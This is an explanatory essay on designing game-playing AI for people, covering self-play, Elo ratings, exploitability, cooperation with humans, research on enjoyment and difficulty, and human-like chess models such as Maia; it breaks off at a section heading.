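# Designing AI opponents and partners for people: why playing to win differs from playing for enjoyment or teamwork

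## What playing to win means, and when it stops being enough

Researchers have mostly judged programs for games such as chess, Go, poker and team video games by head-to-head matches against the strongest opponents available. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) traces this habit back to the early checkers programs. But people also practise against these programs and take advice from them, and game studios use them to stand in for missing human players, as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program's win record is a poor guide to how well it does those other jobs.

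Chess is the clearest case. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess-playing program, or engine, wrote that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware; on the fastest machines it can search over 500 million positions per second. Version 19 is stronger still. A club player facing it at full strength can expect to lose every game, often without being able to say which move was the mistake or what the engine's reply was for. Most players probably wouldn't enjoy that for long or learn much from it unaided. Stockfish's developers set out to build the strongest engine they could, so this isn't a defect.

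### Policies, rewards and self-play

A policy is the rule a player uses to pick actions. Given what the player can observe, it assigns a probability to each available action, for example 70% to one chess move, 30% to another and 0% to the rest. A deterministic policy always assigns 100% to a single action. In recent systems the policy is often a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

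The system is trained to earn reward, a number it receives after it acts. For chess, a designer might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to raise its expected total reward. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward doesn't count in this process, so winning a game that the opponent found dull and baffling earns the same 1 as winning one that the opponent found memorable.

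The type of game depends on how the players' rewards relate to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward, as in a team that wins or loses together. Games that fit neither description, where interests partly overlap, are called general-sum. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls the choice of reward structure "the single most consequential line in an environment specification".

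In self-play, a system improves by playing copies of itself. Its policy for choosing moves starts out more or less at random. The copies play one another, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more probable, and the improved policy replaces the old copies. Then the process repeats. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a single policy can play both sides in a symmetric game like chess, because the program only has to swap the two players' pieces in the input. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and Go this way.

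Self-play lets anyone with a simulator of the game generate as much training data as their computers allow, without any human games. But MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that a learner trained only against itself may later face players who behave quite differently.

### Putting a number on strength

Strength here means how often a system wins, or how much it scores, against capable opponents. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts the expected score per game, with 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

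$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A's rating is 200 points lower. The exponent is then 200/400 = 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. That could mean 24 wins and 76 losses in a hundred games, or 48 draws and 52 losses. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a lookup table instead of this formula and gets the same result. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18, and a 44-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 0.56 in the same table.

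After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses K = 20 for most established players below 2400, so our underdog gains about 5 points for a draw and loses about 5 for a defeat.

One number per player cannot represent everything about who beats whom, though. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors. If they all meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula predicts a score of 0.5 for every pairing, when in fact one player always wins. So a high rating shows that a system beats the opponents in its pool, but some other opponent, possibly one with a low rating, might still beat it every time.

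### The guarantee behind self-play

Game theory measures that possibility separately as exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows a policy's weaknesses can gain against it. A best response to an opponent's policy is the policy that earns the most against it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game that favours neither side, a policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium policy.

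These definitions yield a remarkable guarantee, and the argument for it is short. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the two equilibrium policies, and write $u(x, y)$ for the average reward of the player using $x$ against an opponent using $y$. The opponent cannot gain by abandoning $y^*$. In a zero-sum game the opponent gains only what the first player loses, so no change by the opponent can push the first player's reward down:

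$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every policy } y$$

In a balanced game the right-hand side is zero, so an equilibrium player does not lose on average against any opponent, even one who has studied its policy for years. It can still lose individual games, since luck matters in a game like poker. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker to this long-run guarantee, even where the training used no human data. The program needs no information about people because nothing they do can make it lose on average.

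In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the equilibrium is to throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Against any opponent, this policy wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, for an average score of 0.

Now suppose the opponent is a person who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Uniform play still averages 0. Always throwing paper beats the rocks, ties the papers and loses to the scissors, for an average of 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. This advantage lasts until the opponent notices and switches to scissors, after which always-paper loses every round. One compromise is to throw paper on a fifth of the rounds and play uniformly on the others.

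| Policy | Average against the person who favours rock | Average against its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Paper on a fifth of rounds, otherwise uniform | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

Along this line of compromises, every extra 0.01 won from the person adds 0.04 in exposure to a cleverer opponent. The rate is specific to this example, but the trade-off is general. An equilibrium policy is safe, but it wins less than it could whenever the opponent is weak. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) criticizes poker programs for this, because they commonly treat each hand as a new encounter even though a session can run to thousands of hands against the same opponent with the same bad habits. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average winnings nor exploitability is enough alone, and they propose a score that subtracts exploitability from average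 winnings. They acknowledge that giving the two equal weight is a choice. A designer who expects hostile opponents would weight exploitability more heavily.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds for equilibrium policies, and self-play does not always find one. The simplest form of self-play trains each new policy as a best response to the last. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a process converges, the result is an equilibrium, but it also gives an example of a game with no hidden information in which the process never converges. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as chess, so convergence must depend on how the learner updates its policy.

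Part of the difficulty is that solving a game like this requires random play. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learning method limited to deterministic policies cannot represent the solution and will cycle for as long as it runs. A flat learning curve may then look like success even though the policy is still cycling. More careful methods keep a running tally of how well each action would have done against all past play, and gradually shift probability towards the better ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies from such a run approaches an equilibrium, even if the latest policy is still changing.

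In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the exact best response to a policy, so researchers train attackers against the fixed policy and report the most that any attacker wins. This result is a lower bound on how much a best response would win. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, and attackers have found weaknesses in very strong Go programs. If an attack fails, the attacker may just not have been good enough.

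Adding a third player can break the guarantee even if training goes perfectly. MacQueen and Wright show this with a small game in which two players can each attack the other or attack a third, who can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, the two attackers attack each other while the third player relaxes. Everyone earns 0, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attackers switch to the third player, that player loses twice the value of an attack despite playing its equilibrium strategy. This can happen because the definition of equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing at a time. Games with several players can also have several equilibria. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) identifies this as a way for self-play to fail, because different starting points lead to different equilibria, and some of the resulting strategies may do badly against the opponents the system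 actually meets.

### When the players share a goal

The guarantee fails most completely in common-payoff games, and the inequality above shows why. An equilibrium still means that the other player cannot gain by changing. But the other player's reward is now also the system's own reward, so the inequality turns round:

$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every policy } y$$

The equilibrium score is now a maximum rather than a minimum. The system earns that score with its training partner and at most that score with anyone else, and nothing in the definition limits how much lower it can be.

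In a simple cooperative game, two partners each choose A or B without talking. They score 10 if both choose B, 8 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. A policy trained by self-play from a random start quickly learns to choose B. With a copy that picks each option half the time, B earns 5 on average and A earns 4, so the policy shifts towards B, and B's advantage grows as the copies choose it more often. The trained policy scores 10 with its copy, the highest possible score.

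Suppose, however, that people choose A 80% of the time, perhaps out of habit or because A comes first. The B-player then matches its human partner in only 20% of rounds and scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. A player that always chooses A scores 8 with its copy, less than the B-player's 10, but 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 with people. Anyone who tested the two systems only with copies of themselves would therefore pick the one that does much worse with people. More training would not help, because the B-player has already solved the problem it was set. It lacks information about how people choose, which self-play cannot provide because no people take part. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in games that involve cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with humans, even with infinite computing power. They give the example of a system that learns to communicate only with its copies, which would almost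 certainly not end up speaking English.

One objection is that the example treats people's habits as fixed. A human partner who keeps scoring 0 might well switch to B, and the pair would then earn 10 a round. The A-player does much better in a first meeting, but if the partner switched after 10 rounds, the B-player's total would, after about 22 rounds, pass that of an A-player earning a steady 6.4 a round. So which system is better depends on how long the partnership lasts and how fast the person adapts, both of which are facts about people.

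*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to show that a human mistake can help an AI system in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive tree, the system plans for the worst and takes the branch where it expects 3, but gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human errs in the same way and both get 1. The paper suggests that programs trained without people do well against human experts because the games are competitive, so an unexpected human move generally helps the program.

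This can happen even when the humans make no mistakes. MacQueen and Wright describe a game with two equally good ways to match, where one training run settles on the first and another on the second. Each policy plays perfectly with a copy of itself, but the two score nothing together.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) also distinguishes coordinating with familiar partners from playing with a stranger. In a purely cooperative game, self-play that converges produces systems that coordinate with one another, but playing with a stranger is a separate problem. Trained teams often have arbitrary habits, which researchers call conventions.

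In general-sum games, an equilibrium may not even be a good result for the players who reach it. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5.

### Five objectives

"Good at the game" can therefore mean several things, and a designer has to choose among them before choosing a reward or a test:

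- A system built to win should score as much as possible against capable opponents, which an Elo rating measures, with exploitability as a check on the weaknesses that a rating can hide.
- A system built to be enjoyable should give its human opponent a game that they like, which a designer measures by what players report or show they feel, since time played is evidence of engagement and people may keep playing for other reasons.
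- A system built to play like a person should choose the actions that people of a given skill would choose, which researchers can measure by how often it predicts the move that a person actually made.
- A system built to be a good partner should help its team do well, which calls for measuring the joint score with the people or unfamiliar systems it will work with, and not with its own copies.
- A system built to advise should leave a person making better decisions than they would have made alone, so the measure is the person's own results, together with how often they follow the advice and whether they were right to.

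## What people enjoy in an opponent, and how designers adjust difficulty

A designer who wants an enjoyable opponent has to decide what to measure. It is easy to confuse enjoyment, which is a feeling, with engagement, which is behaviour such as how many matches players start and whether they come back the next week. The two often go together, but a player who has just lost 30 rating points may start another match only to win them back, and a designer who measures playing time would count that match as a success.

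Challenge can mean the player's actual chance of succeeding, which a designer can estimate from ratings or past results, or how hard the game feels. Outcome uncertainty is how open the result looks during play, and it is separate from the chance of winning. Suppose two chess players each win half of their games against each other, but in every game one of them loses a queen in the first ten moves. Their chances are even before each game starts, but hardly any of the games are suspenseful.

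### Flow and internet chess

The best-known theory of enjoyable challenge comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who interrupted people during their daily activities to ask how they felt. People reported high enjoyment during challenging tasks, and he called their state of absorption flow. In the classic version of the theory, flow arises when the challenge of an activity matches the person's skill, while much easier tasks are boring and much harder ones are stressful. The theory therefore predicts that enjoyment of a game follows an inverted U, rising with difficulty up to some point and then falling.

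Internet chess is a convenient way to test the prediction because ratings put the player and the opponent on the same scale. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012), in *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, found that players enjoyed games against stronger opponents more than games against weaker ones, and close games more than one-sided ones. They also tended to enjoy a game more when it felt more challenging. According to Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, players in that study filled in a survey right after each game, and a game counted as close if the two sides had captured pieces of similar total value.

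Enjoyment was highest when the opponent's rating was 262 points above the player's. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives an expected score of about 0.18, which Lomas and colleagues round to a 20% chance of success. The chance of an outright win must be below 0.18, because part of that score comes from draws.

So the inverted U does appear, but its peak is far from an even match (an expected score of 0.5). Perhaps people like being challenged, but they also have more rating points to gain against stronger opponents. Under FIDE's rule with K = 20, a win against an opponent rated 262 points higher adds about 16 points and a loss takes away about 4, while against an opponent rated 262 points lower the two figures swap. Internet chess sites use their own versions of this rule, but they too generally give more points for beating a stronger player. The players in the study also chose their opponents,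 so those who took on much stronger ones may have been the people who like doing that. A survey of self-chosen games can't separate these explanations.

The evidence on close games is firmer, because Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and others later tested their effect in an experiment. As Medical Xpress (2014) describes, 72 undergraduates played four rounds of Speed Slice, a Nintendo Wii game in which each player tries to slice objects on the screen before the opponent does. The researchers controlled how close the scores were by giving players a weak or a tough opponent. *Enjoying the possibility of defeat* reports that players felt most competent when they won by a wide margin but enjoyed closer games more, and that suspense accounted for the difference. The British Psychological Society observed that one of the most influential theories of motivation, which is based on people's need for competence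 and autonomy, does not include suspense. The experiment was small and the game very simple, but it shows that closeness itself makes people enjoy a game more.

### Easier games that people play for longer

Lomas and colleagues also expected to find the inverted U. Their game, Battleship Numberline, teaches children to estimate positions on a number line. In one version, the player reads that a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100 and clicks where 20 should be. In another, the player sees a ship and types its position. An estimate that is close enough produces an explosion and a gold star. The game has no winner, and players can stop whenever they like.

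In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 10,478 sessions to targets of three sizes. A bigger target is easier to hit because it allows a larger error.

| Error that still counts as a hit | Success rate | Average attempts | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the line | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 seconds |
| 5% of the line | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 seconds |
| 10% of the line | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 seconds |

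Players with the easiest targets kept going longest. Even these players missed more than a third of the time, so the researchers thought they might have seen only the rising side of the U. They ran a second experiment with 69,642 sessions, in which some targets covered 40% of the line and some time limits were as long as 30 seconds. Engagement still didn't fall as the game got easier. Lomas and colleagues acknowledge that a peak could exist at success rates above 90%, where they had little data.

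The chess study and these experiments measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The chess players reported enjoyment, while the number-line experiments recorded how long children played, and Lomas and colleagues warn that the two may not correspond. The chess players also knew their opponent's rating before they started, so they could take pride in beating a strong one. The children didn't know whether they had an easy or a hard version, so a child who kept missing small targets could easily conclude that he or she was bad at the game. The number-line game also had no winner, so the children had no close finish to look forward to.

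*Is difficulty overrated?* reports later experiments on some of these differences, again with an online educational game. The first, with 10,472 sessions, assigned some players a difficulty level and let others choose. Moderately difficult levels were best at keeping people playing when they had chosen the level, but the easiest levels were best when players had no choice and no warning. This fits the idea that people will accept a challenge if they picked it. However, only the assigned players got their difficulty at random, so those who picked moderate levels may have been keener on the game to begin with. In another experiment, with 6,511 sessions, close games increased motivation, in line with the Speed Slice result.

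Players' ratings are closer to the chess study's results. *Leveling up fun* analyses nearly 1.8 million votes on levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. In all three, people preferred levels of intermediate difficulty and levels that closely matched what they had expected. Across these studies, people tend to say they like moderate or even high difficulty when they know what to expect, but they tend to keep playing longer when the difficulty is low and unannounced.

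In an educational game, difficulty also affects how quickly players learn. Lomas and colleagues followed 1,392 players over their first 30 attempts and found that those with large targets, which made the game easier, improved more slowly than those with small ones. Players of the easier versions also made more attempts, which could offset some of the slower learning. But a studio that tuned such a game only for playing time would choose the version in which players learn least per attempt.

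### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

People also respond to what they believe about an opponent, apart from how it plays. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) pooled 25 comparisons from nine experiments in which people played against a human, a computer, or both. The pooled difference favoured human opponents, with a Hedges' g of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the responses, corrected for small samples. If responses follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.63 means that a randomly chosen response to a human opponent is higher than a randomly chosen response to a computer about 67% of the time.

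This average combines several kinds of response, including arousal, measured partly by heart activity and skin conductance, and valence (how pleasant the experience was), measured partly by facial muscle activity. For motivation alone, which covers questionnaires on enjoyment and flow as well as players' decisions to play again, g was 0.44. The arousal estimate was much larger, at 1.23, but it comes from only two studies by the same research group. Those two studies supply 14 of the 25 comparisons.

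These two experiments are also the least informative about the label. In both, a real person played in one condition and a real program in the other, so the opponent's behaviour changed along with the player's belief about it. Six of the other seven experiments avoided this problem by deceiving participants, who believed they were facing a person in one condition and a computer in the other when the same kind of opponent played in both. The ten comparisons from these six experiments have an unweighted average of about 0.44. This figure is rough because it counts small and large experiments equally, but it suggests that people enjoy identical play less when they think they are facing a machine. Making a program play exactly like a person may therefore remove only part of the difference in enjoyment.

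The effect varies widely between comparisons. Ito's estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.52 around the average of 0.63. If they follow a normal distribution, about one comparison in nine would show no advantage for human opponents or would favour the computer. The behavioural results are weaker. Of the four comparisons that recorded whether players chose to face the same opponent again, three had effects close to zero (−0.05, 0.05 and 0.19) and one had an effect of 0.59. So there is better evidence that a computer label changes what people feel than that it changes what they do.

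Ito, whose work Sony Interactive Entertainment supported, also warns that there are few studies and that journals may not have published unexciting results. Eight of the 20 experiments in the wider review called the opponent a "computer", and only three used the term "AI". Players in 2026 may well react differently to that term.

### Ways to weaken a strong opponent

Self-play often produces an opponent that is far too strong for most players. The oldest remedy is a fixed handicap. For example, a chess master starts without a knight, or a racing game gives the computer driver a slower car. The opponent can still play its best, and the player can know exactly what the handicap is. But players of different skill need different handicaps, and players who improve need a new one.

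Slowing a program's reactions removes an advantage that no human opponent has. The designer does this by giving the program a slightly old picture of the game. At 60 frames per second, a delay of 12 frames adds 0.2 seconds. A car at 180 km/h covers 10 metres in that time, so the program has to brake and steer with that much uncertainty about where the other cars are. The same delay would make no difference in chess, where reaction speed hardly matters.

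Deliberate errors work in any game. The crudest version plays a random move on, say, 5% of turns. Over a 40-move chess game, such a program has an 87% chance of at least one random move, and when it errs it is as likely to give away its queen as to choose a move that is nearly the best. A better method makes small mistakes more common than large ones. If the program estimates that action $a$ has value $v(a)$, it can choose that action with probability

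$$p(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all available actions and $T$ is a number, the temperature, that sets how careless the program is. Suppose three moves have expected scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the program plays them 73%, 27% and 0.2% of the time. At 0.5, the figures are 47%, 39% and 14%. Raising the temperature makes the program weaker, though its mistakes may still look odd to a human player. Chess designers can also limit how many moves ahead an engine looks.

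Racing games often use catch-up rules, which players call rubber-banding. Suppose the computer car drives 0.5% faster for every second it trails the player, and slower by the same amount when it leads. If the player laps in 100 seconds and leads by 8 seconds, the computer car drives the next lap 4% faster, which cuts the lead to 4.2 seconds. After another lap, the lead is 2.1 seconds. The rule produces close finishes, which people enjoy, but it removes most of the advantage the player gained from good early laps. Players who notice this may no longer find the race suspenseful.

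Foffano and Thue (2019) suspect that when a system changes the game itself instead of playing in it, players who know about the system may feel differently about how much control they have. A fixed handicap that both sides know about doesn't carry this risk, because it stays the same after the game starts.

### A feedback loop, match by match

Dynamic difficulty adjustment means changing a game's difficulty automatically in response to how the player is doing. Catch-up rules do this within a race. Between matches, a designer can pick a target score $p$ for the player and use the Elo formula to work backwards to the opponent's rating:

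$$R_{\text{opponent}} = R_{\text{player}} + 400 \log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a target win probability of 0.5, the opponent's rating should equal the player's. For 0.6, it should be about 70 points lower. After each match, the system updates the player's estimated rating by the usual Elo rule and uses it to pick the next opponent.

Suppose the target is 0.6, K is 40, and there are no draws. The system starts a new player at a rating of 1200, but her true level is 1000. The fourth column below shows her real chance of winning, which isn't available to the system.

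| Match | Estimated rating | Opponent's rating | Real chance of winning | Result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1130 | 0.32 | Loss | 1176 |
| 2 | 1176 | 1106 | 0.35 | Loss | 1152 |
| 3 | 1152 | 1082 | 0.38 | Win | 1168 |
| 4 | 1168 | 1098 | 0.36 | Loss | 1144 |
| 5 | 1144 | 1074 | 0.40 | Loss | 1120 |

Every win adds 16 points and every loss subtracts 24. At the target win rate of 60%, her average gain (0.6 × 16) equals her average loss (0.4 × 24), so the estimate stops drifting. After five matches, her chance of winning the next one has risen to 0.43, still well short of 0.6. The estimate falls by about 11 points a match on average at the start, but the drift slows as the error shrinks. Correcting a 200-point error would therefore take more than 18 matches, and a new player might give up before then.

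Raising K to 120 would make the estimate converge faster, but a single unlucky loss would lower the next opponent's rating by 72 points, and the player would notice the abrupt changes in difficulty. Players can also exploit the loop by losing on purpose. With K at 40, a correctly rated player who deliberately loses five matches lowers the next opponent's rating by 120 points and raises their own chance of winning from 0.6 to about 0.75.

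There may be no single success rate that designers should aim for, since the best target seems to depend on whether people choose the difficulty and whether the designer cares about enjoyment or playing time. Lomas and colleagues cite one theorist who predicted that motivation would peak at a 50% chance of success and another who put the peak between 25% and 40%. The chess players were happiest at about 20%, which would call for opponents about 240 rating points stronger, while the number-line players kept going longest in the easiest versions.

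A 50% win rate doesn't guarantee suspense either, because a player can reach it by alternating between crushing victories and crushing defeats. If people enjoy close games, the system also has to track how close each game is, for instance by recording how often the lead changes or how far apart the scores are near the end.

### A champion racer for ordinary drivers

Sony AI used reinforcement learning to train Gran Turismo Sophy, which could beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Sony released it to ordinary players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023. The Star's *Outsmarting humans just one step for AI video game players* (2023) describes one of its cars using the slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind the player's car, before overtaking. Skilled human racers favour the same technique.

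Racing games long had the opposite problem. Top Gear's *Artificial intelligence might doom us, but it's making racing games better* (2023) explains that a designer used to draw an ideal line around the track, and computer-driven cars followed it for the whole race, returning to it if the player knocked them off. The article calls the resulting races processional and a bit boring, because the player was almost certain to win. Such cars don't give the player a close finish or an opponent to outwit.

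A champion-level AI driver can be just as dull for an ordinary player, for the opposite reason. If it laps 5% faster than the player on a 100-second track, it finishes a five-lap race about 25 seconds ahead, and the player sees little of it after the first lap. Giving it a slower car solves this better than making it drive badly. Its lap times then match the player's, but it still defends corners and looks for a slipstream, which makes it more interesting than a car on a fixed line. A record of beating champions doesn't show whether people enjoy racing against it more.

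### Weaker bots in one game, smarter ones in another

Two field studies have measured what happens to engagement when a studio changes its computer opponents, and they point in opposite directions.

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooting game in which dozens of players land on one map and fight until one player or team is left. Beginners kept dying early and leaving the game, so in 2020 the developers began adding bots (computer-controlled players) to some matches. The game doesn't label the bots, and people usually can't spot them during a match, but they can identify them afterwards in the match records. In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied this change using data on 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020.

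According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, players who met bots played 16.7% more matches and spent 49.3% more time in the game each week than players who didn't. Their time playing with friends rose by 27.7%. Players of all skill levels showed these gains, but the gains were larger among novices. The researchers argue that the bots gave weaker players wins they could credit to their own ability, and that players who felt capable were more willing to join a friend's team.

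The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes the bots as slightly worse than the average human, but the *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* suggest a larger gap. Because long-range shots are harder, the researchers measured skill by the average distance at which a player eliminates opponents. By that measure, 92.5% of the human players were better than the average bot.

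The data also can't support a figure as precise as "50% more play time." The increase was about 2.5 minutes a week, for players who had averaged only about 3 minutes a week beforehand. Most of them evidently didn't play at all in most weeks, and with so many zeros in the data, the percentage depends heavily on the statistical method. A method that handles zeros better put the increase in matches at 78% instead of 16.7%, though both methods found an increase.

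The researchers also did not assign players to bots at random. They compared changes in playing over time between people who met bots and people who played only in human-only matches after the bots arrived, and these groups may differ in ways that also affect how much they play. The researchers checked whether earlier playing habits predicted who would meet bots and found no consistent pattern. They also calculated that an unmeasured difference between players would have to change the odds of meeting bots by a factor of more than 1.7 to overturn the result for playing time. The pandemic also complicates the result, because the data run through the first lockdowns. When the researchers adjusted for US case numbers instead of making their usual week-by-week adjustment, the estimated effect on playing time fell by more than 40% but remained clearly positive.

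Part of the effect may also come from how the study defines it, because players can only meet their first bot in a week when they play. The share of matches played with friends rose by about 33 percentage points in the week of the first bot match, then settled at 8 to 11 points above its earlier level. The later figure better measures lasting change.

Researchers found the opposite in a multiplayer online racing game, where they compared AI-powered opponents with older ones that follow fixed rules, again by tracking how matched groups of players changed over time. On average, people who faced the AI opponents played less and performed worse. The researchers attributed this to two opposing effects. The AI opponents made the game more immersive, which encouraged people to play, but they also made races more competitive, which discouraged people, and the second effect was larger. Highly skilled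 and competitive players responded better to the AI opponents. Engagement rose with the share of AI opponents up to a point, then fell.

The simplest explanation for the difference is how good the opponents were. PUBG's bots were usually worse than the human players they replaced, so matches got easier. The racing game's AI drivers made races more competitive, and so harder for most people. The racing study supports this explanation directly, because engagement was highest when opponents were about as good as the player. The explanation is also consistent with beginners gaining most from the easier PUBG matches and skilled players coping best with the tougher races.

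If an even match is best, weak bots should have bored PUBG's stronger players, yet those players also played more after the bots arrived. Yang attributes this to novices staying long enough to improve and become better opponents for everyone. But the data cover at most seven months after the bots arrived, which is a short time for that to happen. Alternatively, experts may have enjoyed a few easy eliminations because they still had to beat real people to win the match. In that case, the mix of opponents would matter more than their average strength.

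Labelling could also explain some of the difference. George Mason University quotes Yang saying that a win over an obviously artificial opponent may feel less valuable, which agrees with Ito's results. The PUBG study can't test this, because no group of players faced visibly labelled bots. In the racing game, both the old and new opponents were programs, so a general dislike of playing against machines can't explain why people played less after the change.

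Genre is a weaker explanation, because the racing-game players in *Leveling up fun* preferred intermediate difficulty just as the others did. Williams also found, in *The Social Facilitation of Performance, Engagement and Affect in a Complex Videogame*, that human opponents raised engagement among 97 women from the Gulf states who played a driving game, as they tend to in other genres. Racing may well be less forgiving than PUBG, since every stronger car tends to push the player down a place, while a PUBG player can eliminate several bots and feel successful without winning. Competence is the best-supported explanation, but a proper test would vary the bots' strength and their labels independently within one game.

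### The kitten that almost nobody could beat

Mittens looks like a counterexample to all of this. Chess.com released the bot in January 2023 with a picture of a kitten and a displayed rating of 1. It taunted its opponents in the chat, beat nearly all of them, and became very popular. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about one point in 5,600 games against an opponent rated 3000. A designer aiming for an even match, or for the chess study's 262-point gap, would not choose such a strong opponent.

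However, Mittens's popularity measures only engagement, in that people started games against it. Someone may play a famous bot once or twice out of curiosity, or to get a screenshot to show friends, without much enjoying the chess. Flow theory predicts only that people won't enjoy the playing itself for long. Testing that would require data on how players rated their games and how many still came back after the novelty had worn off.

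Mittens also had several features that make a hard game easier to accept. People chose to play it and soon knew from its reputation what to expect, whereas the children didn't know that their targets were small. People also learn little about their own ability from losing to an opponent that beats everyone. Players could also set themselves a different goal, such as surviving for 30 moves, which could be a close contest even though they were certain to lose the game.

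## Playing like a person

A program can be weak enough to lose to beginners and still not play like them. Human-likeness means matching the moves of people at a given skill level. In chess, the usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from human games in which the program picks the move the person played.

A random guess would rarely match the player's move, because a typical position offers 20 or more legal moves. No program can get close to 100% either. Suppose that 60% of players rated 1500 would take a pawn in some position and the other 40% would retreat a knight. Even the best program would predict the capture and be wrong 40% of the time. So an accuracy of 50% may be quite respectable, and a gain of one or two percentage points can be hard to achieve.

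### Weaker is not more human

Chess sites have long offered easier computer opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong engine can look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes an engine's moves more human. They compared the moves of 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, to those of players on the chess site Lichess. Each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 had its own test set of about 500,000 positions. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

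The Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, including the shallowest, predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, so limiting the search depth did not make the engine play like a weak person. At almost every level, one of the deepest versions predicted players best, even though it played far better than they did. But accuracy did not rise steadily with depth, since the depth-1 version did better than the depth-5 version. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) compares the weakened engines to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

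Another way to get a weak opponent is to use an early training version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's self-play method. The best Leela version matched 46% of human moves, but each version did about equally well at every human level. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so a half-trained engine's mistakes aren't especially like those of a weak human player.

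### Learning from human games

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their co-authors then built Maia. It uses a neural network much like AlphaZero's, but they trained it on games between people to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine copies, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia processes the position once, without search, and outputs a probability for each move.

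The nine Maia models matched between 46% and 53% of players' moves across these rating bands. Their worst result, when the model trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version. Each Maia model was most accurate at or slightly above the rating it was trained on, and became less accurate for players rated higher or lower than that. None of the weakened engines showed this pattern.

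This result suggests that weaker players' mistakes are partly predictable. If they chose good moves and just added more random blunders, a model would have no 1100-rated style to learn. Maia Chess reports that even when players made terrible mistakes, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact mistake about a quarter of the time. In one position, the models for ratings 1100 to 1400 all predicted a tempting pawn move that attacks the queen but throws away most of White's advantage, while the models for 1500 and above predicted the correct capture. Still, most moves don't depend much on rating. The 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions.

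### One model for every rating

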